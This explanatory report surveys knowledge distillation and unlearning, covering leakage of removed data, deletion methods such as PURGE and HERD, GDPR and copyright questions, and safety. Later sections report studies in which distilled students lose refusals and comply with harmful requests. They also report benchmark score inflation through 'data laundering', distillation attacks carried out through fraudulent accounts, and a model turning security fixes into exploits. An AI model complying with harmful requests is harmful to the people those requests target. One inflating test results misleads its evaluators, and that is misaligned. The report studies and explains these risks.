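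The teacher's probabilities can also convey some of the knowledge removed from the distillation text. In an example from the online discussion, a company has data centers in two places, one of them secret. A developer deletes every sentence about the secret one from the text but keeps a sentence about the other. When the teacher reaches the location in that sentence, it gives high probability to both places, and the student learns both. In a preliminary experiment with children's stories, the researchers removed the unwanted material from the distillation text but left the teacher unchanged, and the student still acquired the unwanted ability. Filtering only the text did work for Korean, which rarely appears in the same contexts as English. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, student models similarly recovered memorized labels from a teacher's probabilities for other examples.

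Unlearning the teacher is meant to solve this, but Reisizadeh and colleagues' results suggest it may not solve it completely. They found that once a model produces the first token of a removed answer, it can become very confident about the rest. Suppose an unlearned teacher gives the first digit of a phone number a probability of only 0.02, but gives each later digit 0.9 once the earlier ones are in place. If the distillation text contains the number, the student receives the teacher's probabilities at every position, including the 0.9s, and could learn to complete the number from its first digit. A developer should therefore both unlearn the sensitive information from the teacher and delete known sensitive passages from the distillation text.

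None of these experiments distilled an unlearned teacher and then checked the student for individual records. Lee and colleagues removed a language, two arithmetic operations and broad areas of technical knowledge. They note that privacy unlearning has a different goal, which is to produce a model equivalent to one trained without particular data. Their results are much better evidence about removing abilities than about removing individual records, such as a person's address.

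The critic in the discussion also questioned whether unlearning adds anything to filtering, arguing that RMU trains a model to produce noise when it detects harmful text and to behave normally otherwise, so distilling from that model amounts to filtering with a built-in classifier. The researchers answered that small changes in the teacher's probabilities on harmless text may matter too, as in the data center example. Neither side had run an experiment to settle the question.

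### Never training on the material

A developer who can identify the unwanted material before pre-training can leave it out, so the teacher never learns it directly. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first looked for terms associated with biological threats. One version deleted every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored some. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

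The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much training as the best defenses added after training could resist. But they could still use the information when a prompt supplied it, because filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights without removing the general skill of reading a document and applying it.

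Deleting whole documents also discards harmless text and can miss short passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens. The experiments used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the model reads medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces each medical token.

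With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and became slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning. At the largest model size, a model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens to regain its medical ability as an unfiltered model that had undergone unlearning with RMU. A document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many, a far weaker result for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found. Part of the difference could be that O'Brien's team deliberately deleted too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents against false alarms. The studies also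 used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery.

Real filters make mistakes, unlike the perfect filter used for Lee's oracle. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and small increases in its error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more data, but the model loses some general ability.

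Filtering and distillation can be part of the same process. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sensitive personal information and some harmful content before pre-training. The developers later trained one teacher for general ability and another for safety, and combined them through on-policy distillation. Removing a record before pre-training keeps it out of the model that the later ones start from, so the developers don't have to remove it from each one separately. But a filter can only remove what its designers thought to look for, and they can't know in advance who will ask to have their data deleted after training.

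### Deletion requests after students exist

Where the law gives people a right to erasure, a developer may have to remove a record from a teacher that already has students. SISA is the standard method for making such removal exact. Like PATE, it trains a separate model on each part, or shard, of the data and combines their predictions. The developer saves copies of each model, called checkpoints, at several points in training. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last checkpoint before the record appeared.

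This method loses its advantage under ordinary distillation, where every student model learns from the combined predictions of all the teachers. A record in one teacher's shard may have influenced every student, so although retraining that teacher takes little compute, the developer also has to retrain all the students.

Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, solve this with a method called PURGE. It assigns each teacher to one student model, so a record can influence only that student. PURGE divides each student's data into as many chunks as the student has teachers. The first teacher labels the first chunk, the first two together label the second, and so on.

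Suppose a hospital has eight teachers, each trained on an eighth of its patient files, and four student models with two teachers each. The students share 40,000 public examples, so each gets 10,000 in two chunks of 5,000. Training has two stages of ten passes each. The first stage uses the first chunk, and the second uses both:

- Training one student takes 10 × 5,000 + 10 × 10,000 = 150,000 example passes.
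- Training all four takes 600,000, which is the cost of a deletion under ordinary distillation.
- If the deleted file belonged to a student's second teacher, the hospital returns that student to its checkpoint after the first stage. It relabels the second chunk and repeats the second stage, which takes 100,000 passes.
- If the file belonged to the first teacher, the hospital repeats both stages, which takes 150,000 passes.

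If requests are spread evenly over the teachers, the average is 125,000 passes, so PURGE saves 79% of the student retraining. The hospital has to retrain one of its eight teachers in either case. If each of eight students had its own teacher, a deletion would affect only an eighth of the student system and save 87.5% of the student retraining.

Quan and colleagues confirmed the predicted savings on small image classifiers. With 32 teachers and 32 students, updating the students was about 32 times faster than retraining them all. On handwritten digits, PURGE's students scored 97.2%, compared with 97.1% for students of the combined teachers. Adding teachers gradually helped preserve accuracy. A single student that learned from 32 teachers one at a time lost 7.35 points of accuracy on house numbers, compared with 0.18 points under PURGE.

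Splitting the data lowers accuracy, which this comparison doesn't show because both systems used shards. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 categories, the 32 teachers together scored 30.5% and their 32 students scored 26% to 27%. A single network of the same type can exceed 70% when trained on the whole collection.

The savings also shrink when a request covers many records. If one person's 20 records are scattered at random over ten shards, they will land in about nine on average, and most of the system will need retraining. *IDSISA* (2026) estimates before training which records people are likely to delete together and puts them in the same shards. A typical request then affects two to four shards out of ten instead of eight or nine. For personal data, a developer who knows whose records they are could simply group them by person.

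A developer can't apply PURGE to a large language model already trained as a single network. Every record may have influenced every weight, so there is no separate part to retrain. To use PURGE, the developer would have to train many language models on fractions of the data from the start, store their checkpoints, and run several for each answer. Each model would also be weaker because it had seen less text. Quan and colleagues leave tests on large language and vision models to future work.

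PURGE also can't remove knowledge from students that outsiders have trained on the teacher's answers. Outsiders don't know which training records influenced which answers, and they probably didn't save the necessary checkpoints. The teacher's owner can correct the teacher so that it stops producing the affected answers, but the outsiders' students will keep what they have already learned.

### When students teach the teacher

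Deletion is even harder when models learn from one another. *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2026) studies a server whose large model teaches small models on nearby devices and learns from their answers. If the server removes a record's influence only from the large model, the small models can pass it back through their answers, which the paper calls resurrection.

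A simple calculation shows how quickly a teacher can reacquire a deleted record from its students. Suppose three students still carry the full trace of the record. In each round the teacher absorbs a tenth of each student's trace, and its other training then erases a fifth of the total. A teacher that starts the round with no trace ends it with 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 24% of the original. Distillation copies a trace without removing it from the source model, whereas averaging models only spreads the trace among them. If the students also learn from the teacher and lose the trace at these rates, the trace is eventually multiplied each round by 0.8 × (1 + 0.1√n), where n is the number of students. With six students this factor is just below 1 and the trace slowly fades, but with seven it is just above 1 and the trace persists.

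Ding and colleagues' method, HERD, records every exchange and estimates how many further copies each model's trace will produce. It corrects the set of models that requires the least work while keeping the total below a chosen limit. The server also blocks later answers that contain the removed content and checks devices that have been offline before it accepts their answers. In tests with invented facts, HERD left 18% to 52% less of the removed data's influence than the strongest alternative, with 6% to 12% as much correction work.

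HERD gives priority to students that share the teacher's base model, because hidden traits may pass between them even when the server blocks every suspicious answer. For other students, it assumes that knowledge passes only through visible content, an assumption that Tang and colleagues' results make less certain. HERD also depends on a server that relays every exchange and can refuse a student's answers. A company that sells access to its model may have logs of what it sent, but it usually can't tell which answers became training data.

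## Personal data and copyright law when a student inherits content

A legal duty that applies to a teacher model doesn't automatically apply to its students. Under European privacy law, each student's status depends on whether someone could realistically obtain a real person's data from it. In copyright law, courts disagree about when a model contains a copy of a work, and none of the leading rulings involved a distilled student.

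### When a student counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person but not anonymous information. If a model is anonymous, nobody has a right under the GDPR to have anything removed from it. Most of the regulation's duties fall on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to use the data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. For every person in the data, the likelihood that somebody could extract their data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that somebody could get it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment covers all the means that anyone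 is reasonably likely to use, which depend on cost, time, technology and access to the model.

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to document the claim. The evidence the EDPB lists includes tests for membership inference and recitation, the ratio of training data to parameters, and the use of differential privacy. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered.

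Distillation research provides some of this evidence, but it mostly reports averages, whereas the legal test applies to each person. Borkar and colleagues' Pythia student reproduced about 700 of a million passages. If one of those passages contains someone's home address, the student isn't anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for comment until October 30, 2026, treat datasets similarly. If a dataset mixes personal and anonymous records and its holder doesn't treat them separately, all of it counts as personal data. Nobody can neatly separate the records in a model's weights, so one extractable address probably brings the whole student under the GDPR.

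A small student may need to pass a stricter test than its teacher if the developer releases the student for download. The EDPB's opinion distinguishes a public model, which unknown people can attack with unknown methods, from an internal one that only employees can use.

Indirect leakage is harder to assess, because a model can guess correctly about someone without learning anything from that person's data. The draft guidelines suggest comparing the student with a second one built the same way but without that person's records. If both predict that a particular man has heart disease, the prediction comes from general patterns and doesn't make the model personal data. If only the first does, the prediction depends on his records. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

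To apply this to distillation, the developer would have to remove the man's data from the teacher's training data too and retrain both models, which would be very expensive for a large language model. Comparing the student with a baseline is no substitute, because the baseline is trained without the teacher but still on the man's data.

The attacker must also be able to trust the result. In one of the EDPB's examples, a method correctly infers one employee's salary, but the inference doesn't count because nobody can tell which employee earns it. The average attack in Zhang and colleagues' study was weak by that standard. It identified 1.8% of the records in the teacher's data while wrongly flagging 1% of the records outside it. If only one candidate record in 100 had been in the teacher's data, about 98% of the flagged records would be false alarms.

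But some people can be much more exposed than the average, as Jagielski and colleagues found, and under the draft guidelines an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person. Revealing that someone's data is in the dataset can be enough. In another of the guidelines' examples, an attacker learns this way that someone belongs to a rowing club, because the dataset covers only its members.

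France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, also bases its assessment on whether personal data can realistically be extracted from a model, in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). This is all guidance, and courts could interpret the GDPR differently. The law may also change. According to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks*, EU institutions were still negotiating reforms to core GDPR concepts when the consultation opened.

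### When the teacher's training was unlawful

The EDPB's opinion also considers what happens after a developer has unlawfully used personal data to train a model:

- If the model retains the data and the same developer keeps using it, regulators decide case by case whether the later use is also unlawful. An order to delete the data would prevent its further use.
- If the model retains the data and another company uses it, regulators consider whether that company made appropriate checks. It should have looked at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a violation.
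- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, so the earlier violation doesn't make later use unlawful.

A student doesn't quite fit any of these cases, because it is a new model rather than the original model used by another organization. The second case still suggests that a company should investigate a teacher before training on its answers. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, an organization that collects a dataset and another that trains a model on it are each in principle responsible for their own use of the data. By the same reasoning, a company that trains a student on answers from another company's chatbot would be responsible for any personal data in the answers it collects.

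The third case means that distillation could be a lawful way to remove personal data. Suppose a hospital trained a teacher without a valid legal basis, then distilled it into a student that is anonymous. The hospital could keep using the student, although regulators could still fine the hospital for the original training and, where proportionate, order it to erase a dataset or a model. The hospital would need strong evidence that the student was anonymous, because the EDPB doesn't accept a mere assertion.

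### US orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models built with wrongly obtained data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and algorithms and some of the pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built with data from children who used its Kurbo app.

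The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the company to delete images from its facial recognition system and anything developed from them. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to do the same.

None of these cases involved a distilled model. The Everalbum settlement covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, which could include a student whose teacher learned from it. A company could argue that the student learned only from the teacher's answers. The settlements leave this open because no court had to decide whether the wording covers a student. They also mainly bind the companies that agreed to them, so an order against a teacher's owner wouldn't normally require an unrelated company to delete its student. The FTC could make future orders clearer by naming distilled models.

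### Whether a model's weights contain a copy

Copyright protects how a work expresses something, such as the words of a song, but not the facts it contains. A phone number may therefore be personal data without being protected by copyright. Copyright can apply to the copies a developer makes for training and to any copy inside the finished model. A copy inside the model matters most when the student's developer never had the original work.

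In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions about whether AI models contain copies of works they were trained on. In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, successfully sued OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could reproduce. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court held that the models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form and that it didn't matter exactly how they stored them. The models often gave the memorized tokens probabilities close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

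OpenAI relied on an EU law exception that permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court applied the exception to the preparation of training data but not to the training itself. In the court's view, lyrics that remained in the finished model no longer served any analysis.

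The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It recognized that lyrics are difficult to remove from a model but still held OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. As of September 2026, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the case as pending before a higher court in Munich.

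The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still claimed that Stability AI had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", meaning the model itself. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of a work. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* reports that the judge found Stable Diffusion didn't store or reproduce any of Getty's works, so it wasn't an infringing copy even though its developers had used copies during training.

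In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" could have far-reaching effects on AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* notes that the court never ruled on the abandoned training claim. The appeal was still pending in May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

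The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the courts made different findings about what the models contained. The London finding doesn't apply to every image generator, since Jiang and Zou's diffusion models produced near-copies of some training images. Wyczik criticizes the Munich ruling in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, arguing that treating incidental memorization as copying stretches the legal meaning of reproduction and undermines the exception for data mining.

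Under the Munich approach, a student that can reproduce lyrics could contain an infringing copy even if it was never trained on the original text. EU and UK copyright law both expressly cover indirect copying, so the student's developer couldn't avoid liability just by showing that the lyrics came through a teacher.

Under the London ruling, a student that stores no copy of a protected work isn't an infringing copy, regardless of how its teacher was trained. But if the student does store one, the ruling might not help its builder. Getty argues on appeal that a model can be an infringing copy without storing a copy of a work. If that argument succeeds, a court might have to decide whether it extends to a student trained on such a model's output.

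### Training on material derived from a work

US courts have mostly focused on fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a trial court treated market harm as the most important factor and found that the plaintiffs hadn't proved it. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the court didn't consider whether the model's weights were copies.

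On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had built a search tool for lawyers. The case concerned headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw. ROSS trained its tool on memos that used the headnotes. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, ROSS argued that its use was fair, partly because the tool's output didn't infringe copyright.

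The court held that the headnotes were protected by copyright and rejected the fair use defense. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

Of these cases, ROSS is the closest to hard distillation. The company trained its AI system on memos derived from the original text, much as a student trains on a teacher's answers. It was liable even though this use was indirect and its tool didn't reproduce the headnotes for users. A company that trains a student on a teacher's close paraphrases of a protected book might face a similar claim.

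The comparison is limited because most of a general chatbot's answers don't closely follow one protected source. ROSS was also building a competitor to Westlaw, which made market harm easier to establish. The court stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, but lawyers expect the court's reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

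Interest groups disagree about the decision. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) describes it as a warning to generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court wrongly applied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

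The table applies each approach to a student whose builder never had the original work. Its entries are inferences, because none of the courts considered such a student.

| Approach | If the student can recite the work | If it learned only facts or general style |
|---|---|---|
| Munich | The student probably contains a copy | The student contains no copy |
| London | The student might be an infringing copy | The student isn't an infringing copy, unless the appeal changes the test |
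| Third Circuit | The builder may be liable if the training text contained protected expression and its use wasn't fair | The builder is probably not liable if the training text contained no protected expression |

The last cell of the table depends on the training text, because a student can train on protected passages without being able to reproduce them. An extraction test on the finished student therefore can't show that its builder did nothing wrong.

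### The laundering argument

Critics worry that companies could use distillation to launder data. A company might train a teacher on books it had no right to use, use the teacher to generate new text, and train a student only on that text. It could then delete the teacher and claim that the student's training data was entirely its own.

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji showed something similar with test scores in *Data Laundering* (2024). They trained a teacher on the questions in a benchmark, then distilled it into a student using other data. The student's score on the benchmark rose, although it hadn't trained on those questions directly. A check of the student's training data would have missed the source of the improvement.

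If a company unlawfully copied books to train a teacher model, it remains liable for that copying even if it distills the teacher into a student and then deletes the teacher. The student can also be an infringing copy. In *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of any work it has memorized. They count a work as memorized if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. That reasoning would apply equally to a student, because it depends on what the model contains and not on how the content got there.

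Defenders of distillation can argue that copyright never protected much of what a student model inherits. Anyone may read a history book and write another about the same events in their own words. If a student model learns the events but none of the author's expression, copyright gives the author no claim over the model's weights. Distillation also often, but not always, reduces recitation of memorized text.

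The laundering argument is therefore stronger as a concern about enforcement than as a claim that every student of an unlawfully trained teacher must also be unlawful. If a developer deletes the teacher and keeps only its synthetic text, an author may have little evidence of the original copying. In privacy law, the EDPB's opinion rejects the broader claim about students if the later model is anonymous. US fair use law might treat the student less favorably if distillation was part of a plan to exploit protected works, but ROSS doesn't settle that question.

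### What the EU AI Act requires developers to disclose

Records of which models were used to train which others would make laundering harder to hide. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template, as datenschutz notizen's *The CNIL on AI and data subject information* explains. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, has a section on synthetic data, where providers must say whether they created any for training, including through distillation, and name any general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate it.

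Providers must also keep technical documentation on the origin of their training data and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of open-source models are generally exempt from this requirement unless the models pose a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

These documents may identify a student's teacher, but they don't list the people or works that the teacher memorized. A reader could look up the teacher's summary, but it would describe the teacher's training data only in general terms. The synthetic data section of a summary covers only data that the provider created or had others create for it. If the provider scrapes a website full of another model's answers, the summary may list them as ordinary web data.

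Many small students may not need a summary. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model is general-purpose if it can generate text or certain other content and its training used more than 10²³ operations. The one-billion-parameter students in He et al. each trained on about 4 trillion tokens before distillation and 60 billion during it. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 2.4 × 10²² operations. Running the 7-billion-parameter teacher would add only about 0.08 × 10²², so the total is about a quarter of the threshold.

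### One erasure request and three students

Suppose a chatbot gives out a woman's home address, which its developer scraped from several websites, and she asks the developer to erase it. The developer has already distilled the chatbot's model into two students, one that runs on its own servers and one that anyone can download. Another company has trained a third student on the chatbot's answers.

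Some of the developer's duties are clear from the text of the GDPR. The woman needs a legal ground for erasure, such as unlawful use of her data, and exceptions protect interests such as freedom of expression. If her request is valid, the developer must delete her address from any training text it still holds, including text it generated for distillation.

The developer may also have to tell others about the request (*Rectification and erasure under GDPR in ML supply chains*, 2026). It must notify third parties it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that are using the data. The company behind the third student is responsible for any personal data it controls, so the woman can also send that company a request. People who run the downloaded student for purely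 personal purposes generally have no duties under the GDPR.

Under current guidance, the developer should test the teacher and both of its students separately. The CNIL recognizes two main remedies, retraining and output filters, according to *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, and the developer has to show that the one it uses works. The developer could immediately filter the address from the outputs of the chatbot and the student on its servers, then remove the address from both models when it next retrains them.

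A filter wouldn't protect the woman from people who had downloaded the second student, because they could turn it off. The CNIL's guidance is more useful here. Under it, developers can handle several requests in one periodic retraining and should give users the updated model, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. A contract can also require users to run only regularly updated versions. But if the developer released the student under a permissive license without that condition, the developer may have no way to make users switch.

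For the third student, the developer could search its logs for answers that contained the woman's address. If it had sent such an answer to the other company, it should normally notify that company, which would then have to check its training text and its student. If the logs contain no such answer, the student could still have learned related information, but the developer would have little specific to report.

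The company might also be unable to find the woman's data. According to the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, a controller that can't identify people doesn't have to keep its training data just to respond to their requests. This limits unnecessary storage of personal data but makes it harder to trace what a student learned.

In soft distillation, a developer might give another company the teacher's probabilities for an address without writing the address out. It is unclear whether that counts as disclosing the address and triggers the duty to notify. It is also unclear how much retraining a regulator would consider proportionate to delete one person's data, especially when several companies would have to retrain models they hadn't designed for deletion.

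Regulators also haven't set a numerical limit for an "insignificant" likelihood of extraction. Suppose the third student gives the correct address once in 1,000 attempts and a different wrong address in each of the other 999. An attacker who didn't already know the address couldn't tell which answer was right, so the student might pass the test. If the correct address appeared 20 times and the wrong answers still varied, the attacker could identify it by counting, and the student would probably fail.

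## Dangerous knowledge, unauthorized distillation and oversight of small models

Privacy and copyright law concern particular records and works, but a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks, doesn't come from any one passage. It combines facts with the general skill to use them. Distillation can pass on that skill, and a student model's refusals often weaken in the process unless its developer works to keep them. US officials and AI companies have cited this risk in accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Government tests have found weak safeguards in some of those companies' models, but the tests don't show that distillation was the cause.

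### Combining skill with facts from elsewhere

Dangerous tasks require both facts and general skill, as does repairing an unfamiliar engine. A mechanic can look up how tight each bolt should be, but still has to find the fault and notice mistakes. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the task about 35% of the time. If better general skill raises its success rate on each step to 98%, it will complete the task about 82% of the time without learning any new facts.

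Distillation tends to pass on skills more readily than facts, so a student could gain this reliability from its teacher and get the missing facts from a document or another model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a case where a model's skill was combined with outside facts. GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. The published fixes supplied the facts about each flaw, and the model supplied the skill to exploit it. In biology, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that general-purpose agents could help users remove safeguards from specialized biological models, in which case neither model would need both the skill and the knowledge.

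Abilities transfer unevenly from DeepSeek's R1 to its students, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on text written by R1. The table, from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), gives scores on hard competition math (AIME), a broader set of math problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
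| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than the 25% it would get by guessing. This fits the general pattern, because science questions depend more on stored facts. But the steep fall on AIME indicates that very small models lose difficult skills too. Epoch AI also compared the students with ordinary Qwen models and found that these would need several times as much pre-training compute to match the students' GPQA scores, and at least a hundred times as much to match their MATH scores.

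Small models already know some of the relevant facts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters answered 51% of the biology questions correctly, and one with 1.5 billion answered 67%. On chemistry and cybersecurity, they scored between 34% and 44%. Guessing would give 25%. But choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a plan, and the scores don't show whether the knowledge came from a teacher model.

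A model's skills seem to matter even when the facts are public. Scale AI gave non-experts biology problems from benchmarks, such as troubleshooting virology experiments. People with access to several frontier models consistently outperformed people who could only search the internet. Part of the advantage probably came from the models' ability to select and explain information that a search could also have found. The result doesn't show that the same people would succeed in a laboratory.

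Models with these skills soon run on cheap hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models often optimize them for particular benchmarks.

### Whether students keep refusing

Companies protect their models mainly by training them to refuse harmful requests and by running separate classifiers on their servers to check requests and answers. A student can inherit only the tendency to refuse, because the classifiers aren't part of the teacher.

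*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless training data can weaken refusals. The researchers started with student models whose developers had already trained them to refuse, and distilled larger models from the same families into them on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Half the loss came from forward KL and half from the reference answers. The training text was either plain text or in a chat format, with special markers separating the user's words from the model's.

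The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests. Each student's figures come from the benchmark on which its compliance rose most after distillation.

| Student and benchmark | Before | Ordinary training, chat format | Distillation, plain text | Distillation, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
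| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The Gemma, Qwen and Llama students all became less safe after distillation in the chat format. But ordinary training on the same instructions reduced safety just as much in the Gemma and Qwen students, so the teacher was probably not the main cause. Only the Llama student became clearly less safe with a teacher than without one.

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their figures suggest that the combination of formats matters more. When only the Gemma student used the chat format, it complied with 18.3% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 51.4% when the teacher used it too. One drawback of plain text is that students trained on it improved less at following instructions.

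Students that train only on a teacher's text can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on the answers of a medical model, Meditron-7B. The student responded unsafely to 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the original Llama model. However, the teacher had few safeguards to pass on, and the test doesn't show whether fine-tuning on ordinary medical text would have had the same effect.

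The loss can also be small. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares six students of R1 with the models DeepSeek built them from. The students identified risky content with 74.0% accuracy, down from 76.2% for the original models. Extra safety training raised the students' accuracy to 83.1%.

Developers can use distillation to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses a teacher steered so strongly toward refusing that it turns down nearly all harmless requests. The teacher's students learned to refuse harmful requests without learning to refuse harmless ones. Whether a student refuses therefore depends largely on what its developer trains it to do during or after distillation.

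### The dispute over distilling competitors' models

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies have collected billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hide who is using the models. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

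Anthropic had made similar accusations in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

Distillation isn't illegal, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. But collecting answers this way can break a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. US officials have also warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property.

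Anthropic also argues that models built through illicit distillation "lack necessary safeguards" and could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A White House memorandum, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), accuses distillers of deliberately removing security protocols. These are separate claims, since a student model can lack safeguards simply because its builder never taught it any.

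Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised it in July, according to a US official familiar with the meeting. The Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate and notes that leading companies routinely distill their own models, so the disagreement is about permission and scale.

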